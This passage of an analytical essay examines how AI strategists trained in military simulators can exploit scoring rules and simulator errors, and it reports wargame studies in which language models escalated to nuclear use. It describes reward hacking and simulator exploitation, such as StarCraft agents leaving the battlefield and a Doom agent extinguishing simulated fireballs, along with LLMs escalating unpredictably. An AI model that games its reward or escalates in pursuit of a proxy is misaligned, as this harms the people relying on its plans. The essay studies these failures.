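The StarCraft agents did learn to spare their enemies for points, but a better-known story about an AI system in a military simulation never happened. In 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit that a simulated drone had killed its operator. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* retold the story, in which the drone decided that its operators were getting in the way of its mission, and later carried a correction. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports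 that the society added a notice to its website on 2 June. According to the notice, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said, "We've never run that experiment," so the story is not evidence of how any trained system behaves.

### Waiting for the enemy to arrive piecemeal

Even without shields that regrow, a score based on losses can favour the wrong campaign. A simple model of combat shows how. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed it during the First World War for battles in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting, and both sides are equally effective, each side loses soldiers in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it:

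rate of Blue losses = k × R

rate of Red losses = k × B

The constant k measures how deadly each soldier is. From these equations, B² and R² both fall at the same rate, 2kBR, so the difference between them never changes:

B² − R² = constant

Suppose Blue has 1,000 soldiers and fights all 800 of Red's at once until Red has none left. Under Lanchester's square law, Blue ends with √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 soldiers, so it loses 400.

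If Red instead arrives in four separate groups of 200, and Blue destroys each group before the next arrives, each fight reduces B² by only 200², or 40,000. After four fights, Blue has √(1,000,000 − 160,000), or about 916 soldiers, and has lost about 84. Red loses 800 soldiers in both cases, but dividing its army cuts Blue's losses by almost four-fifths.

Learned agents can discover this kind of advantage themselves. In another of the StarCraft battles, six Zealots face 24 individually weaker Zerglings. The agents in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* learned to send one or two Zealots to draw most of the enemy away and die, while the others hid in a corner and easily beat the few Zerglings that came near. The survivors then attacked the rest from behind and killed them one by one. This was excellent play in a battle where the only goal was to kill every enemy unit.

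A war aim may not allow time for this. Suppose Red's 800 soldiers surround a city with ten days of food, and Blue's aim is to relieve it before the food runs out. If Blue attacks now, it meets Red's whole army. If it waits behind a river, Red will send its groups across one at a time, a week apart, starting today, and the last group won't arrive until day 21.

| Result | Attack now | Wait behind the river |
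|---|---|---|
| Red losses | 800 | 800 |
| Blue losses | 400 | about 84 |
| Red losses for each Blue loss | 2.0 | about 9.6 |
| Red losses minus Blue losses | 400 | about 716 |
| City relieved in time | Yes | No |

Waiting scores much higher than attacking, whether the score is the loss ratio or Red's losses minus Blue's. Developers could add a bonus for relieving the city, but with the second score, the bonus would have to exceed 316 points to make attacking the better choice. With a bonus of 300 points, which might seem large when each soldier counts for one, the policy would still learn to let the city starve.

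Waiting would be right if Blue only wanted to defeat Red's army with few losses. The example also depends on a model that leaves out a great deal. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Italian army major Gallitelli (2025) cites South African mathematicians who have serious doubts about applying Lanchester's theories to real battles, although wargames often use these theories. He also describes an analysis of 752 battles from 1904 to 1991 that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful, along with many other factors such as morale, surprise and training. The exact figures in the table therefore matter less than the conflict between saving soldiers and meeting a deadline, which real commanders also face.

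### When the enemy can replace its losses

Replacements create a stronger incentive to delay. Suppose Red receives 200 new soldiers every week and sends them straight at Blue. Blue loses about 20 soldiers in each fight and replaces them before the next one. After a year, Red has lost 10,400 soldiers and Blue about 1,050.

Blue could instead attack Red's main force of 800, capture the railway that brings the replacements, and end the war in the first week. A score based on total enemy losses would give this plan 800 points. Fighting off the weekly attacks would earn more than that by the fifth week, so the policy would score lower if it ended the war in the first week.

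Discounting doesn't solve the problem. With one decision a week and Black and Darken's discount of 0.93, a stream of 200 points a week is worth up to 200 ÷ (1 − 0.93), or about 2,860 points, at the start of the war, which is still more than three times the 800 points for ending it. Subtracting Blue's losses makes the quick victory look even worse, because Blue loses 400 soldiers under that plan.

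Red's replacements, like the StarCraft shields, let a policy earn points repeatedly for damage that the enemy repairs. The formula from Ng and colleagues would remove this gain by deducting 200 points whenever 200 replacements arrived. Developers could instead deduct points for each week of war, but the deduction would have to exceed the points the policy could earn in a week, and a real enemy might receive replacements faster than the simulated one.

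### Body counts in Vietnam

The American war in Vietnam is the best-known human example of pursuing enemy losses instead of the war aim. Captured ground meant little in that war, so the number of enemy dead seemed a clearer measure of progress. American commanders hoped to reach a "crossover point" at which the enemy lost soldiers faster than it could replace them, but North Vietnam kept sending more.

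The count also distorted what commanders knew about the war. According to Gallitelli, units exaggerated enemy deaths and understated their own losses to please their superiors. Even with an accurate count, commanders would have learned little about how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites a finding by General Douglas Kinnard that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success, but the military continued to require the counts.

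The comparison with an AI strategist has limits. Officers exaggerated enemy deaths because they had superiors to please and often couldn't verify the numbers, while a simulator counts enemy deaths exactly. A policy trained there couldn't gain from false reports, so it would raise its score by changing how it fought. The officers also had other sources of information about the purpose of the war and could object to a measure or ignore it, whereas a policy trained from scratch learns what to pursue only from its score.

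Vietnam is a much closer analogy for a misspecified score than for goal misgeneralization, because the measure itself rewarded the wrong result. It shows that an organisation can keep using a score based on losses long after most of the people involved have stopped believing in it. It does not show that counting enemy dead caused the American defeat, which had many other causes.

### A preference that outlasts the points

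Developers who noticed these problems might remove the loss points once the AI strategist had learned to fight, then begin a second stage of training that correctly rewards only the war aim. This would remove some bad habits but not others. A strategist that let its enemies recover would start losing campaigns, so training would discourage that habit. But if every besieged city in the second stage had food for two months, a strategist could wait behind the river, destroy Red's groups one by one, and still always reach the city in time. It would receive the full reward and could keep its preference for destroying the enemy first, much as the maze agents kept preferences from their earlier training.

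In the real war, the city has food for ten days. The strategist has accurate information about the food and the enemy, but it still waits for Red to arrive piecemeal. It destroys the Red army with few losses while the city surrenders. This would be goal misgeneralization, because the strategist fought competently but would score poorly on the reward used in its final stage of training, which was correct.

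This sequence is a projection. The StarCraft agents exploited loss points while those points were still part of the reward, and the maze agents kept old preferences in a setting without combat. No published experiment appears to have removed the loss points from a trained combat agent's reward and then tested whether the agent still preferred to destroy the enemy.

Points that follow the formula from Ng and colleagues would not rule out this failure either. Their theorem guarantees that the extra points don't change which policies are best in training. If waiting for the enemy and hurrying to the city both achieve the war aim in every training campaign, both may be among the best policies, and the theorem does not determine which one training will find. Points for enemy losses would still guide an inexperienced policy towards destroying forces, because it would receive those points long before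 it first relieved a city.

### Training with fewer points

Developers could also leave out the extra points from the start. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) tested this in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, using agents that defend simulated computer networks. Most such agents train on dense rewards, which combine various penalties to give feedback at nearly every step. Bates and colleagues compared these with sparse rewards, which give feedback only in a few clearly good or bad situations.

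Bates and colleagues' first simulator, Yawning Titan, had networks of 2 to 50 computers. An attacker tried to take over one computer after another, and the defender could scan the network, restore a computer or place a decoy. The second, MiniCAGE, had 13 computers in three connected parts, including an important operational server. They trained agents 25 times for each reward and setting and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. They judged all the agents by the average number of computers the attacker controlled, whatever reward the agents had trained on.

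| Reward at each step in Yawning Titan | Computers lost, Yawning Titan | Computers lost, nearest equivalent in MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if the attacker holds none, −1 if it holds all | 2.00 | 1.35 |
| +1 if the attacker holds none | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| −1 for each computer lost, plus penalties for costly actions | 6.21 | 1.41 |
| −1 for each computer lost | 6.29 | Not tested |
| −1 if the attacker holds all | 10.29 | 2.77 |

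The two sparse rewards that included a point for a secure network gave the best results in both simulators. The difference was especially clear on the 50-computer network when the attacker moved first in each step. Agents with either of these rewards found the best possible strategy in all 25 training runs, while agents with dense rewards never found it.

These results support using simpler rewards, but they are weaker evidence that agents learned the wrong goal. One of the dense rewards subtracted a point for each computer lost, which is almost exactly what Bates and colleagues measured. It missed computers that the attacker took and the defender restored within the same step, but there could be very few of these because the defender had only one action per step. The agents trained on this reward therefore also scored badly on it. They probably failed to learn a good strategy, rather than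 learning to pursue the wrong goal skilfully.

In MiniCAGE, the best choice of reward also depends on the defender's aim. Agents that earned points only for a secure network allowed far fewer serious intrusions into the more important parts of the network than agents trained on the standard dense reward. They also restored computers less often, although their reward did not penalise this disruptive step. But the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 under the standard reward. In about the worst 5% of cases, the agents rewarded only for a secure network lost an average of 3.11 computers, compared with 2.02 for agents with the standard reward. An owner who cared mainly about keeping the server running, or about avoiding the worst outcomes, might prefer the dense reward.

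The sparse reward that punished only complete defeat did worst in both simulators. Bates and colleagues explain that as a defender improves, it is completely defeated less often, so it has less to learn from. With the rewards for a secure network, even a beginner earned some points and could learn to keep earning them, because each episode began with the network secure or nearly so. Bates and colleagues warn that other safety-critical tasks may not start so close to success, and they do not claim that sparse rewards are always better.

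Some war aims are already met when the fighting starts. Taiwan is autonomous before an invasion begins, so developers could reward an AI strategist for each day Taiwan stays autonomous, without giving points for sunk ships. Reopening a closed strait or relieving a besieged city is harder to train for, because an untrained policy might never achieve the aim and would then receive no reward. Developers could start some simulated campaigns with the strait almost clear, so that the policy succeeds early in training, and then start campaigns further from success as it improves.

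## Simulator errors that a strategist can learn to exploit

A scoring rule can reward only what the simulator computes. If the simulator overstates an action's effect, training will favour that action just as it favours a sound tactic, because both raise the score.

Comparing more plans makes the problem worse. Suppose an AI strategist compares 100 plans that would each be worth 50 points in a real war, and the simulator's errors vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest simulated score will average about 75. If the strategist compares a million such plans, the highest score will average about 99, but the winning plan will still be worth 50 in the war. Real simulator errors aren't random, because they follow from how developers built the software, but training still favors plans that the simulator overrates.

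### What combat simulators get wrong

The best-known criticism of combat models is *The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991), which called the US Defense Department's approach to building and using them "fatally flawed". Davis and Blumenthal were both insiders. Davis had worked on RAND's Sam and Ivan models, and the paper grew out of a workshop of scientists who had all built military models.

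Critics complained that ground-combat simulations calculated losses in elaborate detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes stored in the data, although history suggests that all three do much to decide wars. Despite this detail, the weapon-by-weapon calculations often predicted losses far higher than any on record.

Officers learned false lessons from such models. Some games gave each large hexagon on the map a single average terrain, so players concluded that certain regions were impassable when they were not. Others understated the effect of surprise, speed and flank attacks, so players concluded that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. A policy trained from scratch would learn the same lessons, and these errors would make it too cautious to try a flank attack that could win the war.

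Leaving something out has the opposite effect when it would have discouraged an action. In a simulator without civilians, a strategist can shell a town without penalty, and no scoring rule can correct this because the software doesn't compute civilian harm. Corbett's squads fight over a mock village, but his list of rewards has no entry for villagers. Similarly, if a simulator has only two sides, no foreign government can send weapons to the victim of an invasion or close its ports to the invader.

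Many simulators also give the policy perfect information. Black and Darken's managers always had the enemy's location, and Corbett gave his squad the exact coordinates of its objective. In such a simulator, sending out a patrol takes time and reveals nothing, so training would remove any tendency to scout. Training would also not reward keeping troops back in case the enemy appeared somewhere unexpected.

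Scripted opponents are another source of error. According to Davis and Blumenthal, large exercises limited the speed of simulated Soviet attacks to what Western officers considered plausible, although Soviet doctrine called for faster ones. A policy trained against that script would learn to rely on time to respond that it might not have had against a real Soviet army. If a script always sends its reserves towards the first attack, a policy can win every campaign with the same feint.

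Such errors can persist because armies often accept a new model for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Davis and Blumenthal list some of the tests used, such as whether the model gives the same answers as the old one, only faster, and whether it agrees with the impressions of the most senior officer involved.

### How well the models match real battles

Armies seldom check a campaign model against a real campaign. One exception began in 1987, when the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency commissioned a database of the Ardennes campaign, the German offensive in Belgium and Luxembourg in the winter of 1944–45. The agency gave its theatre-level model the historical forces and starting positions, ran it 16 times, and compared 33 days of simulated fighting with the record. Lawrence (2019), in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases*, calls this one of the few real validations outside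 the work of the Dupuy Institute, which he directs.

Eight days into the campaign, when the real German advance was near its limit, the average simulated front had much the same bulge as the real one, including a spike towards Namur. But along the seven southernmost routes the simulated Germans hardly moved, while the real ones had advanced 13 km on average. Overall, the model produced more movement, more destroyed weapons and more casualties than the real campaign. The agency had also sent each reinforcing unit to the sector where it had actually fought, so some of the commanders' most important decisions in the test came from history.

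An AI strategist trained on that model might have learned to overestimate how far attacks go and how much they destroy. The agency has since stopped using the model. Lawrence adds that nobody had used a similar database of the Battle of Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, to validate a campaign model.

Researchers have used both databases to test Lanchester's equations, with poor results. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted the daily losses particularly well or consistently better than the others. With suitable coefficients, the laws all gave about the same result.

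This matters for training because the laws reward different tactics. Under the square law, Blue in the earlier example saved about 316 soldiers by waiting for Red's army of 800 to arrive in four groups. Under Lanchester's linear law, each side's losses are proportional to the product of the two forces:

rate of Blue losses = rate of Red losses = k × B × R

The difference B − R then stays constant, so Blue loses 800 soldiers whether Red arrives all at once or in groups, and waiting saves nobody. The records of two of the best-documented battles in history don't show which law is right.

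*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports a better fit after modifying the equations with a principle from physics and applying them to Kursk and to Iwo Jima, the battle for a Japanese island in 1945. Its errors for German losses at Kursk stayed below 0.5%, compared with 7% for the conventional equations in the opening phase. The conventional equations often predicted losses less accurately than simply using the average loss would have. But these are fits to finished battles, and a formula can reproduce the battle that supplied its coefficients and still fail to predict the next one.

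Davis and Blumenthal had already identified this problem, writing that the outcomes of past battles bear no relation to the raw ratio of forces but make sense once a model accounts for terrain, preparation, training and organisation. Some of these factors may be unknown before the fighting, so the models are sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at predicting it. Different models also give different results. In 1989, analysts' estimates of the smallest force that could hold NATO's front in Central Europe ranged from 15 to 45 divisions. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) notes that a 1975 RAND study recommended a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work.

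*Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compares Russia's performance in Ukraine with eight years of RAND wargames played by people, mostly about a Russian attack on the Baltic states. The real Russian army was worse equipped and trained than the researchers had expected, had supply problems from very early on, and did not follow its own planning principles. NATO countries also gave Ukraine strong and united support, although Ukraine was not a member. The games were not failed forecasts of this war, because they concerned a different one, for which RAND assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously.

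A wargame of the actual invasion of Ukraine predicted events better. In *The Wargame Before the War*, Lacey, Barrick and Barrick (2022) report that Marine Corps University played out the invasion's opening days in the two weeks before it began, and that the result closely resembled the real situation, with two major deviations. They were judging their own game, and they published on 2 March 2022, less than a week after the invasion began. The game is evidence that experienced players can anticipate the start of a campaign, the part that depends least on how each side adapts.

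### Agents that left the battlefield

Unlike the StarCraft agents that exploited the scoring rule by letting enemy shields regenerate, agents in other experiments on the same benchmark exploited the edge of the simulator. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that his team had trained agents without the extra points for damage. The rewards rose, and the team thought the agents were learning to win small battles. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the agents had moved their units out of the area where they could control them. Outside it, StarCraft's built-in program took over and fought the battle fairly well.

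The reward correctly recorded the victories but not who had won them. The researchers wanted to train agents that could fight, so they changed the boundary to stop the built-in program from taking over. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the researchers had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, the same behaviour would count as a fault in the reward. Whether a failure is attributed to the reward or to the simulator therefore depends partly on which one the developers choose to fix.

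Dharna and colleagues also describe agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable walls, boxes and ramps. At first the world had no edge, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to push a ramp out through the new wall, where the seekers could not use it, by shoving it into a corner at the right angle. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it across the floor, because the software let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

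Board wargames have a milder version of this problem. An army at the edge of the map can't be attacked from that side, so a policy could learn to fight with one flank against the edge. A real army is exposed on that side unless a coast or mountain range protects its flank.

### Fireballs that went out only in the model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) measured how much an agent's performance can differ between a simulator and the real environment. Their "real" environment was a level of the video game Doom in which the player survives by dodging fireballs thrown by monsters. They trained neural networks on recorded play to predict what happens next in the game, then used those networks as the simulator. A much smaller network learned to dodge entirely inside it.

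The agent did extremely well in the simulator, but for the wrong reason. Dharna and colleagues recount that it found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed. It could also access the simulator's internal state, which made these flaws easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy tends to reach situations unlike those the simulator learned from, where the simulator's predictions are wrong.

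They then adjusted how much randomness the simulator added to its predictions. The scores below are the average number of time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness setting | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived about 210 steps in the real game. An agent trained in a simulator with little randomness was nearly perfect there but did no better than the random agent in the real game. Of the five trained agents, the best in the real game had the second-lowest simulated score, and a developer who chose by simulated score would have picked the one that did worst in the real game.

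Some military simulators may come to work this way. Students at the US Army's staff college built an AI agent to predict the outcomes of plans. It is also a learned simulator, although it relies on a language model's general knowledge rather than recorded play. A planner trained against it might learn to word a bad plan so that the agent predicts success.

### Fleets designed for the rulebook

Computers were exploiting the rules of wargames long before deep learning. In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used a program called Eurisko to design space fleets for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction game. Players had a fixed budget to build a fleet under long, detailed rules. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles and modified both the designs and its own rules of thumb for improving them, while Lenat reviewed the results and discarded unpromising ideas.

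Most players built balanced fleets, but Eurisko's winning 1981 entry consisted largely of a great number of slow ships with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to make a fleet's overall mobility more important. Eurisko's new fleet destroyed its own damaged ships because they lowered its average mobility. It won again, and Lenat stopped competing after the organisers threatened to end the tournament if he entered a third time. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%, so the fleets are not evidence of what a program could have discovered alone.

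Unlike the Doom agent, Eurisko never faced a change of environment. The tournament used the same rules it had exploited, so its strange fleets were good play. The danger for an army is that a simulator's rules only approximate war. Suppose nine ships can make 30 knots and a damaged tenth can make 10. Sinking the damaged ship raises the fleet's average speed from 28 to 30 knots, so a rule that rewards average speed favors sinking it, while a real admiral would send it home.

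### Head-on attacks in AlphaDogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16s. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that Heron Systems' agent beat those of seven other companies and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the agent scored 213 kills against the other programs and lost 16 times, and that the human pilot never fired a shot.

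Heron's agent often flew straight at its opponent and attacked with its gun as the two aircraft closed. US Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because the aircraft could collide, and they require pilots to keep a safe distance around each aircraft. Aviation Week's *DARPA* notes that the simulation left out this safety "bubble". The agent was therefore using a tactic that the contest allowed but that the human pilot had trained for years to avoid.

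The simulation also made the tactic easier. In place of a gun, each aircraft had an invisible cone, 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, that pointed forward from its nose and damaged an opponent held inside it. If one degree is the full angle, the cone was about 52 feet across at its far end, which is wider than an F-16. Two jets flying head-on at 400 knots each close a 3,000-foot gap in just over two seconds. The agent knew the exact position and motion of both aircraft, so it could aim during those two seconds more precisely than real sensors might allow.

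In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), DARPA's programme manager mentions peculiar behaviour in the fights and says the agent may have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that the organisers had not considered. He had not shown that it was. The training rules exist to protect pilots in peacetime, and a head-on attack might work in a real war, especially for an uncrewed aircraft. The 5–0 result therefore shows that the agent mastered this contest, but not how much of its advantage would remain with a real gun and imperfect sensors.

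### When an artifact becomes a goal

The Doom agent's trick failed outside the simulator because no movement puts out a fireball in the real game. The agent died about as soon as one that moved at random. This capability failure gives little evidence about whether the agent had the wrong goal, since an agent whose only goal was to survive would have failed in the same way.

A simulator error leads to goal misgeneralization only if the AI strategist learns to value a state that it can still competently bring about in war. Suppose that whenever a missile hits an enemy headquarters, the software marks the headquarters as destroyed and all the brigades under its command stop fighting. The score rewards only the war aim of keeping the enemy out of a city, and it is correct in every simulated campaign, but destroying the headquarters always saves the city in the simulator. In the real war, a strategist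 that has learned to value destroying the headquarters finds and destroys it, but the brigades fight on under their deputy commanders.

The strategist's next decision matters because it depends on what the strategist learned. If it had only learned a false prediction, reports that the brigades are still advancing should lead it to use its remaining missiles against them. If it had learned to value destroying headquarters, it would find and destroy the deputies' command post too, then look for the next one, while the brigades entered the city. It would still be skilled at finding command posts but would score low on the original reward.

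Before a war, developers could correct the software so that the brigades keep fighting after their headquarters are hit, then run the trained strategist again without further training. Missiles should be scarce enough that using them on headquarters means losing the city, since otherwise both goals would allow the same plan. A strategist that switches targets after the first strike had a wrong prediction, while one that keeps striking headquarters probably has a wrong goal.

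The test works less well on a policy that can't revise its predictions. A network like Black and Darken's stores a single estimate for each action that combines what the action will lead to with how much that result is worth. If its estimates for attacking a headquarters are high, it will keep attacking regardless of the reports, and nobody can tell from those estimates whether the policy has a mistaken belief or a mistaken preference. Developers can still test the policy by moving the headquarters, protecting it or adding decoys. If the policy finds a new way to reach the headquarters each time, the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralization applies.

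The other cases give different results under this test. A strategist that had learned to value a fleet's average speed could go on sinking damaged ships in a real war, since nothing would stop it from doing so efficiently. The StarCraft agents could have left a real battlefield as easily as the simulated one. Foerster does not say whether agents trained before his team changed the boundary kept walking out afterwards. If they kept leaving even though nobody was fighting for them any more, this would suggest that they had come to value leaving rather than winning.

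### Simulation-trained controllers that worked in reality

Learned controllers do not always depend on simulator artifacts. In December 2022, after AlphaDogfight, DARPA and the US Air Force first had AI agents trained in simulation fly the X-62A, a modified F-16. Safety pilots were on board and could take over. The testers reported no major problems but found differences between the simulated and real results. By September 2023 the agents were flying dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, including nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet.

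The team had to change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. It started with defensive manoeuvres before allowing attacks, and the agents had to follow the training rules that the 2020 contest had left out. The flights show that the agents could fly and fight safely, but not that they were better than human pilots, because the Air Force did not announce who won the dogfights.

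Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a drone controller in simulation, then flew the real drone and recorded where its motion and its camera-based position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added these differences to the simulator and trained the controller further. It went on to win 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Other robotics teams randomly vary friction, weight and similar quantities during training so that the controller can't rely on any one simulator error.

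These successes are good evidence that skills learned in simulation can transfer to reality. They are weaker evidence about whether goals transfer, because a race or a dogfight has the same aim in the simulator as in reality. The drone has to fly through the gates in both. An AI strategist's war aim, however, may depend on government and civilian decisions that its simulator leaves out.

Engineers can also check a simulator's flight physics far more easily than its model of a campaign. An aircraft can repeat the same turn many times in a day while instruments record its speed and position, and an error in the simulator shows up within seconds. Unlike the physics of flight, an enemy army changes its behaviour to defeat its opponent, so even an accurate model of its last campaign may be wrong about the next.

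A test can show much more if it is repeated. Suppose one simulator gives a side a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 40%. If the side wins a single real campaign, the result favours the first simulator by only 3 to 2. Twelve wins in 20 independent trials would favour it by about 5 to 1. Flight testers can arrange 20 trials, but the Army's analysts had the record of only one real Ardennes campaign to compare with their 16 simulated ones, so they could not tell how far the real campaign differed from what usually happens in such a campaign.

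Armies can still check parts of a campaign simulator. They can clear practice mines, time a brigade's march over bad roads, or measure how far away a radar detects a ship, and then correct the software as the drone researchers did. These tests would have caught the two-day mine clearance in the earlier strait example. But no exercise can measure whether an enemy government will accept a truce after losing half its fleet, or whether its brigades will keep fighting once their headquarters is gone.

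## Language models as strategists in wargames and on real systems

A language model is trained on histories, treaties and memoirs before its first simulated campaign, and it can explain why a government might accept an armistice or regret a victory. As a strategist, it therefore seems more likely than a policy trained from scratch to pursue the war aim itself instead of a proxy.

Later training can strengthen this knowledge or displace it. Most commercial models go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. A defence ministry could then add training on simulated campaigns. The wargame studies below all tested off-the-shelf models without this added training, so they show how existing models play. We have to infer from other work how training on a campaign score would affect a model's goals.

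### The 2024 studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one language model each run a fictional nation. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2 Chat and GPT-4-Base separately. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and lasted 14 one-day turns. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers told the models in the prompt that their actions would have real-world consequences, and did not mention a simulation.

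All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when the game began without a conflict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that details of the prompts probably affected the results.

GPT-4-Base was the most escalatory and unpredictable of the five models, and the only one without RLHF. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study, *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), takes this as a sign of how much such training matters. The result is some evidence that RLHF restrains a model, but GPT-4-Base differed in other ways too. It was worse at following instructions, and its prompts left out the record of past actions because they would otherwise have been too long.

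*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts. The experts, in 21 teams, played a two-move game about a clash between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated whole teams in the same game, 80 times per configuration. The briefing listed the President's three priorities in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

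GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for eight. The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but there was no clear pattern in the second. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at the Chinese vessels about 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4, although both had the same briefing.

These models are now several generations old, so their rates of escalation say little about current ones.

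### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each led one of two nuclear-armed states modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without the numbers that ranked their severity. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won.

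Tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The table shows the results by model. The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
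| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The 95% figure may slightly overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counts every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats.

Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, because the software sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one to represent error or miscommunication. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

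Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models used none of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to the starting line, which they did 45 times. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

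A third explanation is that the rules of the game rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead ended the game. Strategic threats gained much less territory before either side had used a nuclear weapon than they did afterwards. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have worked out during a game that escalation gained territory. A concession gained nothing, and the software could not represent a settlement that both governments preferred to continued fighting.

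Some of the prompts also strongly encouraged escalation. The prompt for a scenario about an expected surprise attack included the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". Another, for a scenario in which defeat meant the destruction of the regime, instructed the models to consider all options.

GPT-5.2 was much more aggressive in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of these but in only 17% of the others. In one game, the side that held more territory after turn 15 would get mining rights. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The game then ended, so later consequences of the strike could not affect the result.

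A deadline in a real crisis might have a similar effect, but this experiment can't show how large it would be. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, and several of them described defeat as total or final. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

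### A stated objective or a disposition from training

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their game between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the analysts gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. When the analysts then told Red to resolve the dispute on its terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

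League and Dawson propose that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, not from the models' dispositions. Their evidence is thin. They report "just a few runs each" of the three set-ups and elsewhere call the work a "three-run study". Suppose nuclear weapons were used in all three games with the objective and in none of three games without it. If the three nuclear games were distributed at random among the six, this split would occur one time in 20.

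They also name two differences between their early games and Payne's, the free choice of goals and the free choice of moves, and say they don't know which one mattered. They want to vary the two separately in a few hundred games with one model and one scenario.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the training text. The best-known works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts rarely reach a model's training data.

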